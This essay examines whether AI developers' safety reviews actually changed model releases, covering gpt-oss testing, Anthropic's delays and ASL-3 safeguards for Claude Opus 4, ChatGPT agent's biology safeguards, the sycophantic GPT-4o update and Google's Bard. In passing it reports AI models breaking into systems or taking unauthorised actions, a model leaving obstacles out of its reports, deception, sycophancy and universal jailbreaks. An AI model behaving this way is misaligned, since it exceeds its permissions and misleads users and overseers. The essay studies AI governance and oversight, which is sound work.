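METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR counted eight. OpenAI limited the review to additional tests and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and it considered only changes it could make within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards. METR made one, which METR considered low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model.

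METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not share them. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

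### Did the tests change the model or only the date?

As far as outsiders can tell, the tests changed only the release date. The recommendations OpenAI says it adopted improved its tests or its account of them. The model's own protections were older, since OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the data used in the first stage of training, which it could not have done in July. That filtering doesn't seem to have helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction.

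The researchers tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so OpenAI may have trained it a little more before release. They don't report changing it because of the results, though a test that finds no serious problem gives a developer little reason to change the model. OpenAI was unwilling to launch until it had more evidence, but the public record can't establish whether bad results would have stopped the release.

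It is also unclear who asked for the delay. The advisory group may have insisted on more tests, or Altman or the researchers may have decided on them before the group met. The timing fits the outside review reasonably well, since the 16 working days between the announcement and the release were just enough for changes that OpenAI had to complete in 14. But METR's account gives no dates for the review, and the draft METR first read described experiments on o4-mini, so OpenAI was already developing the method before it had results for gpt-oss.

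### Anthropic's three delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed new laws to slow AI development and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken, including delays at three stages.

| What Anthropic delayed | Amodei's reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the necessary standard | Until the classifiers improve |
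| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | He gave no length |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better security for its weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Some press reports confused the release pause with the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the release of Anthropic's latest model, although the passages he quotes from the essay give no length for the release pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the paused releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, led with the training. Both headlines were correct,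 but a reader who saw both might have thought one was wrong.

Only the paused releases count as delays. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic pushed back "some model launches" after finding that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The standard is higher for those models because each harmful request the classifiers miss can do more damage.

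However, Amodei does not name the delayed models or give their original release dates, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how late they are. He also doesn't say whether the classifiers missed dangerous requests or blocked so many harmless ones that customers complained. His wording suggests the first, but better classifiers would help with both problems, and the second is partly commercial. He doesn't say who proposed the pause either, so it could have been the staff who tested the classifiers or Amodei himself.

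The delay to internal deployment limited how Anthropic could use the model while it continued testing. Companies have good reason to be careful at this stage, because an AI agent inside a laboratory may have access to valuable code and powerful computers. The restriction presumably slowed some of Anthropic's own work, but it did not by itself delay anything for customers.

A company can also keep a model internal without a review blocking its release. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best at the time.

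### Was the training delay real?

Pretraining produces a base model, so a launch review had nothing yet to examine. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a related experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

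Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company doesn't start pretraining a new model every week, so a pause at a convenient time may cause little delay. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post that quotes the passage in full, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for very little, and that somebody would probably expose it.

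I̶t may be both sincere and cheap.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published, ABC News reported. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise makes it harder to argue that the announcement was costly. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help settle the question if they can see the original training schedule and publish what they find.

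### Why else would a company be late?

Weak performance is one reason companies delay releases. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, from the spring to the autumn or later. Meta's engineers were struggling to make the model much better than earlier ones, and some staff doubted that the improvement justified a release.

Shortages of computing power also delay releases. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of graphics processors, so subscribers to its cheaper plan had to wait.

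A delay is harder to classify when a company is fixing several things at once. Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023 but did not release the largest, Gemini Ultra, until February 2024, explaining that it was completing safety checks and refining the model. A few days before the announcement, The Information had reported that Google was postponing its launch events because Gemini did not reliably handle some non-English questions. The safety checks were probably real, but Google might have needed most of those two months even without them.

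Reasons other than safety could also explain OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in July 2025. OpenAI may have wanted time to improve the model before people compared it with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. It may also have wanted to release gpt-oss close to GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss.

Safety was probably still the main reason for the July delay. OpenAI published an expensive and unusual study that bore directly on whether it could release the model, and outside reviewers confirmed that OpenAI had improved the tests. If the company had mainly wanted to catch up with Kimi K2, it would have had less reason to do that work before the launch. Altman had also attributed the June delay to a research result when he could have cited safety. That makes his July explanation a little more credible, though he never provided evidence for the June one.

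### Training pauses and government holds

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused model training for safety reasons. These pauses can delay a later release, but they are not release decisions.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, its first such pause. The announcement followed break-ins by its agents and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened its security and monitoring during the pause. Its largest planned training run remained on hold afterward. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products continued.

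Forlini writes that OpenAI had committed to pausing development once a model reached Critical. The *Preparedness Framework* is slightly less strict because it requires safeguards without specifying a pause, but a company that lacked those safeguards would have to stop at least some of its work until it had them. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical, and then began requiring monitoring whenever staff used the model with tools.

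The public can't tell whether OpenAI's pause delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, because the company's August statement gave no planned release date. The rollout began in early September, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's second training halt, also in September, was separate from the tests that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that stops training after an embarrassing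 accident may not do so when its routine tests produce the same warning in private.

Governments can also hold a model back. In June 2026 the public lost access to Anthropic's latest model, but accounts are thin and disagree about who was responsible. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, says the US government pulled the model, Claude Fable 5. oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s suspension turns AI release into policy*, a commentary on a BBC report, calls it Anthropic's suspension and says the company's executives met senior White House officials.

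In either case, Anthropic had already released the model, so its own review had presumably approved it. If the government demanded the suspension, the episode is evidence of the government's power, not the review's. It might count against the review, but only if the government had found a danger that Anthropic's staff missed, and the two accounts don't establish that.

Amodei wants governments to have a more formal role. According to Johnson, he has suggested that Congress could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted. Under such a law, a company might delay a launch because its reviewers objected, because the centre ordered it to, or because it expected such an order. Outsiders could then attribute the delay to the company's review only if they knew when the government first intervened.

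## When do reviews approve a release only on conditions?

Since 2025, developers have released several models only with extra safeguards or only to certain customers. The best-documented cases are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent (July 2025). Each company feared that its model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Neither could tell for certain, so each launched its model with the safeguards its framework requires for models that can do so. The safeguards were substantial and had drawbacks. But Anthropic had been building most of its safeguards since at least October 2024, so it isn't obvious how much the review of Opus 4 added.

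### The threshold Claude Opus 4 may have crossed

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required every model to have at least ASL-2 protections, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic thieves. A model needed ASL-3 protections once it reached the CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. Anthropic compared this help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

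Under the policy, Anthropic could stay at ASL-2 only by showing that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which meant moving to ASL-3 and checking that the model didn't need ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, as they do under the current policy.

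### What the tests found

Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how the company reached that conclusion. The results in Anthropic's system card are mixed, and the decision depended on how the company interpreted the borderline ones.

In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

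| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |

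Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That was sensible because the groups were small and each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points. If the internet-only group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the ratio between the two groups' scores would have been above three. However, every participant made at least one critical error, and a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

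The two virology tasks, which required the model to use tools in long, multi-step processes, were more worrying. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of them. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Some of the other tests were of little use. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the average human expert on a virology test with images, so a high score no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a safe one. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

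Anthropic launched the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day with only ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, and the rules called for more evaluation of models in that zone. Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 anyway, citing the specialists' assessment and the planning trial, which had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Some critics doubted that the evidence was good enough. Still, the review process set different conditions for two models launched together, which would have been unlikely if the review were a formality.

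### Was ASL-3 a precaution or a requirement?

Anthropic's policy required it to apply ASL-3 if it could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. It could have kept testing in the hope of a clearer answer, but it could not have launched at ASL-2 in the meantime. *Activating ASL3 Protections* makes the decision to apply ASL-3 sound optional, describing it as proactive and saying the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

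The history makes the role of the tests less clear. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After launching it in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start finding their faults.

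Even if Opus 4's results had been reassuring, Anthropic would presumably have launched it with the same protections and perhaps removed them later. The tests made the planned protections mandatory. The review of the previous model probably had more influence on how Anthropic released Opus 4, because it gave the company the warning. But Anthropic does not identify who made the decision after Sonnet 3.7, so it may have come from the reviewers, the chief executive or the staff who were already building the safeguards.

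### Which protections were already under construction?

Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it launched Opus 4, and said its teams were already building the ones meant to prevent misuse. The list included real-time classifiers that check questions and answers, slower monitoring of past conversations, a procedure for responding quickly to new attacks, and special access for vetted users. All four were part of the system that protected Opus 4.

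The classifiers mattered most. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained separate language models to tell them apart. At launch they covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. Anthropic worried less about someone extracting a single fact, because it expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

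Security followed the same pattern. The October list already included a rule that staff needed a colleague's approval to reach the model's weights (its trained parameters), a block on unapproved software, and decoy files to catch intruders. Anthropic had since added a notable control that was not on the list, limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would make a thief take a long time to copy them and be easier to catch. Anthropic called this control experimental and its first version preliminary.

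The review required evidence that all this worked. Under the policy, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, have people attack the defences, show that it could repair them quickly and write up the case in a Safeguards Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy did not specifically require classifiers. Anthropic might have built them without the review, but it would have had less reason to prove that they worked before the launch.

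The policy probably also made Anthropic start work on its ASL-3 safeguards earlier. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, an article on the 2026 rewrite of the policy, reports that the company credits the policy with speeding up those safeguards. Anthropic is praising its own policy, but the October 2024 list supports the claim because it shows the company was organising the work around a standard that no model yet had to meet.

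### How demanding was the standard?

The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make its model "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that others might expect protection against unlikely routes too, or defences that never fail, but argued that the burden of meeting those expectations would far outweigh the benefit.

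The evidence that the classifiers on Opus 4 worked was fairly good but partly indirect. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, only four got past all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. But the classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, aimed to block fewer harmless requests and dealt with biology, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. Its staff and outside partners also tested versions close to the final one, and Anthropic had fixes available for the few effective jailbreaks they found.

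Staffing is the easiest requirement to check. Anthropic estimated in its policy that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5–10% of employees, and it counted 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles". It barely met the target, and it used a generous definition of who counted.

Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It kept them and extended them to later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

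### A security requirement changed eight days before launch

Anthropic put a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 14 May 2025 and released Opus 4 on 22 May. The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights.

| | Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
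| Anthropic must guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", from people with no access to systems that process model weights |
| Anthropic need not guard against | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | State-compromised insiders, and "sophisticated" ones, meaning people who have such access or can request it for a limited time |

The new version defines "sophisticated" by an employee's access, not their skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on the right system counts. The main text of both versions lists "internal employees" among the groups Anthropic must defend against, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed the change.

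Critics noticed the exemption within days and argued that it might cover a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not said how many people could get access or defined "systems that process model weights". They also doubted that a company could be well protected from organised criminals if it wasn't protected from its own engineers, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic's standard still covers organised criminals, and its defences include measures against hijacked laptops and stolen passwords. But some defences against dishonest engineers also work against criminals who have taken over an engineer's account.

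Anthropic called the revision minor and explained in the new version's changelog that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, and the company said the main worry with those models is sabotage by the AI system itself.

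The reply is reasonable for biology, at least in the short run, but weaker for AI research, because a competitor or government that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own work, possibly with fewer precautions. Critics also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, and that some of those would be well worth stealing.

The reply explains why a lower standard might be acceptable, but not why Anthropic needed it that week. Critics suspected that the company's security met the new wording but not the old. If they were right, and Anthropic had already concluded that it couldn't rule out ASL-3, it would have been in breach of its own policy until 14 May. The earlier version of the policy required Anthropic, if it wasn't ready, to use interim measures that gave the same level of protection, such as moving the weights to an isolated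 network, or as a last resort to delete the weights.

There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have used interim measures for a few weeks and found them too expensive to keep. It may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, although that would have left eight days to finish the review. Or a late security check may have shown that the old wording required more than anyone had intended. Knowing when Anthropic made its capability decision would rule out some of these.

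The process for changing the policy is a further weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met the standard, and they also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. They can therefore respond to a failed requirement by proposing an easier one, and only the board can stop them. To its credit, Anthropic published both versions of the policy, a marked-up comparison and its reasons before the launch. Without these, critics would have had much less evidence.

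An earlier change drew a similar complaint. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, seven weeks before launching Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for launching the model without having defined ASL-4. As the company's defenders replied, the policy did say which abilities would trigger ASL-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for them, but the policy did not yet specify the ASL-4 safeguards. This mattered less than the security change, because Opus 4 was well short of needing those safeguards.

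### ChatGPT agent and biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and complete long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across it.

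The test results were again ambiguous. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below the median human expert. SecureBio found it about as capable as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. One OpenAI staff member, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), called releasing it without comprehensive safeguards "deeply irresponsible".

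OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical biology advice that could be used for good or harm. One classifier then checked all traffic for biology content, and a second, slower model classified each flagged answer as safe or unsafe to show. Staff and automated systems looked for users who kept trying to get prohibited help, and OpenAI could ban them or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

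The best evidence that these safeguards were more than a description of the product is that OpenAI changed the product when testers found specific faults. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked successive versions over four rounds and found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. Sixteen outside testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on closer inspection that the content was allowed.

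The tests had limits. OpenAI planned to send the patched system back to the institute, so the institute had apparently not yet confirmed all the fixes. The second model caught about 84% of the dangerous conversations in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI also had people without biology training answer questions with and without the agent, and found no large benefit from using it. But the study was only big enough to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one.

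Security is harder to assess. OpenAI's framework requires a model rated High to have strong protection against theft as well as misuse. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review published about a week after the launch, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to have met that standard, and argued that even if it had, the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. Anthropic's footnote, by contrast, drew criticism because its wording was precise enough to compare with the previous version.

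OpenAI gave the agent to paying ChatGPT subscribers and planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted biologists fuller answers but still no help with weapons. It kept the condition for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that the company also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, again as a precaution.

### Restricted access to hacking models

In cybersecurity, a classifier often can't distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones, because a company testing its own server and a criminal attacking it may ask a model the same question. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relied more on controlling who could use their models.

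| Release | Conditions | Who could use it | How long the conditions lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Monitoring for misuse; identity checks for advanced security work | Paying ChatGPT users first, then developers | OpenAI kept and expanded the vetting |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Defensive security work | Selected technology companies and maintainers of important software | Anthropic had no plans for general release |
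| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards for a model rated Critical | OpenAI's customers | GPT-6.2 Astra had the same rating in November |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable; vetting for Mythos | Anyone for Fable; approved organisations for Mythos | Still in force in early December |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. As with ChatGPT agent, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Ordinary users could still write software with it, and security professionals could verify their identity to do work that OpenAI's systems might otherwise block. In April OpenAI loosened this condition only for vetted defenders, offering them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer security requests.

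Anthropic went much further with Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. This was expensive, because Anthropic gave up selling its best model to most of its customers.

Yet Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The most costly condition in the table therefore came from outside the company's formal framework. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of part of that system card, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of the policy, which relies less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. Such a judgment can account for dangers that a list of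 thresholds leaves out, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which finding led to which restriction.

OpenAI's framework clearly applied to GPT-6 Astra, but the security measures, staff monitoring and training pause of August mostly governed what happened inside OpenAI. Customers got Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company determined that it might be Critical, the framework's highest rating. The speed of the release alone proves nothing, because the framework allows a Critical model to be released if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

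Anthropic later made restricted access permanent. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Ordinary customers could use an earlier Fable model by June, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Offering both versions is probably better than withholding a useful model from everyone, provided that Fable's classifiers work and Anthropic vets Mythos applicants carefully.

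### How to recognise a binding condition

Almost any safeguard can look like a condition of release once the model is out. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, had planned since January to launch its model with a misuse classifier. On 27 February the review body approves the launch "on condition that a misuse classifier is in place". The minutes record a conditional approval, but the reviewers have changed nothing, because the classifier was already part of the plan.

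Suppose reviewers require the classifier to stop 95% of requests for attack code, in a test run by people outside the product team. If it stops only 80%, the launch has to wait. The product team can fail this condition because it is specific. OpenAI's first biology classifier had to catch at least 95% of biology-related conversations, and it caught 96%. Anthropic's requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts" left much more to interpretation.

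Somebody also has to check the condition before launch, while failure can still affect the date. The seven jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent are good evidence of this, and so is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone launches because its classifiers weren't good enough. A promise to add a safeguard later is much weaker, because enforcing it after launch would mean taking something away from customers. The standard must also stay the same until the check is over. If a company can't meet a requirement and rewrites it a week before launch, the requirement didn't bind it, even if the new version is sensible.

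The hardest part is usually tracing a condition to the review, which takes a dated record showing that the reviewers asked for something the product team had not already planned. Research ethics boards routinely put their required changes in writing, whereas AI developers tend to publish a finished list of safeguards. For Opus 4, the most useful record would be whatever Anthropic's reviewers wrote after testing Sonnet 3.7. The condition came from the review if they asked for ASL-3 on the next model when the product team had planned to launch without it, but not if they endorsed a schedule the engineers had already set.

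Finally, a binding condition makes the company give up something it values, such as sales, computing power or the patience of customers whose harmless questions the model refuses. Anthropic's classifiers involved sacrifices of this kind, and withholding Mythos Preview from most customers involved a larger one. But the sacrifice can shrink once a company learns to sell the restricted version. Approved organisations may pay well for a model their competitors can't get, and the company might then keep the restriction for commercial reasons long after the danger had passed.

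## What happens when reviewers or testers object and the launch goes ahead?

OpenAI, Google and Axon, a maker of police equipment, have each gone ahead with a plan after their own testers or reviewers raised doubts about it. OpenAI reversed its release within days. Google released its chatbot and kept developing it. Axon lost most of its ethics board and then paused the project.

An overruled objection shows that the reviewers deliberated, because they reached a conclusion the company didn't want. It also shows that the review did not bind the executives. More careful reviewers would not have changed that, since the reviewers had already done their job. But a single overruled objection doesn't prove that a review never binds. If executives accepted every objection, the reviewers would in effect be making the launch decisions, which OpenAI's framework deliberately leaves to the company's leadership.

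### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, in that it not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of checks.

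| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reports no failure |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
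| A/B tests | Whether a small group of ordinary users preferred it to the old version | They seemed to like it |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could block a launch directly. The company was also working on tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet none of the pre-deployment tests measured it.

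Some expert testers worried about the change in the model's tone and style, though they did not explicitly call it sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later it called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

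The A/B test results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because they counted the same kind of ratings used in training. OpenAI had trained this version with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a test too, so the good result partly reflected the training. The testers' vague discomfort was the only warning that didn't depend on user ratings.

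Still, the objection was mild. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone asking the company to stop the launch, and it does not name the people who decided. OpenAI also wrote it after a public embarrassment, when it was clear which warning had mattered. If testers find something slightly off in most updates, ignoring them in April was more reasonable than it now seems. Companies rarely publish the doubts that staff had about a successful release, so outsiders can't tell how common such doubts are.

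OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and concluded on Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal limited the harm, but OpenAI was responding to what happened after release, so the reversal isn't evidence that the review worked.

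### Has OpenAI used its new rule?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on rough measurements or testers' impressions alone, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add pre-deployment tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with users who volunteered to give feedback.

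The clearest case where OpenAI may have later applied this rule is its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception. In early 2025, a poor result on deception probably would not have blocked a launch by itself, so OpenAI seems to have become stricter. But it might have cancelled the model even without the rule, because a deceptive agent that can use a customer's tools is a more obvious danger than a chatbot that flatters people.

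A known behaviour problem does not automatically stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite knowing that the model sometimes left obstacles out of its reports. A company can reasonably consider blocking a release over a fault and then decide the fault is small enough to accept, but this leaves a lot of room for judgment.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier case than the one OpenAI had described in its promise, because the model had done badly in evaluations. In April 2025, the evaluations were good and only the testers were uneasy. The hardest test of the rule would be whether OpenAI held back a model that scored well and pleased users when experienced staff distrusted it.

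### The edited risk assessment of Google's Bard

The reviewers of Google's chatbot Bard reportedly made a much stronger objection. They recommended blocking its release.

Google's leaders had been pushing for speed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a meeting at which Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who directed the group that reviewed products for ethical risks, attended, and in a recording she summarised Walker's message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

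Gennai had also prepared her group for compromises. According to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she told them in December 2022 that products still had to score 100% on matters such as child safety, but that "80, 85 percent" might be enough on fairness.

Many other employees had doubts about Bard. One who tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote on an internal message board that Bard was worse than useless and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were poor.

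In March 2023 two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Google's Bard and recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

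The accounts are partly compatible. Gennai could have added some risks, softened the description of others and deleted the recommendation in the same edit. Her explanation that reviewers weren't supposed to make recommendations also makes it more likely that they had made one. The main dispute is whether her changes made the assessment more accurate or more convenient, which only a comparison of the two versions could settle. The two news reports may rely on the same unnamed people, so they may not be independent.

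Which version the senior leaders read matters even more. If they read the original recommendation, they overruled their reviewers openly and can be held responsible. If they read only the edited version, they may not have known that the reviewers objected. Giving reviewers more power would address the first case, but the second requires a way for them to send findings to the decision-makers without a manager rewriting them. Sharing the full assessment widely among staff, as Anthropic now does with its Risk Reports, would make such a rewrite harder to hide, though reviewers' early drafts could still disappear.

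Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, which would mean the objections led to conditions on the launch without stopping it. But employees told Bloomberg that by December 2022 Google's leaders had already decided the public might forgive the flaws of products called "experiments". The reviewers didn't submit their evaluation until the following March, too late to have prompted the label, although they may have influenced the safeguards and disclaimers.

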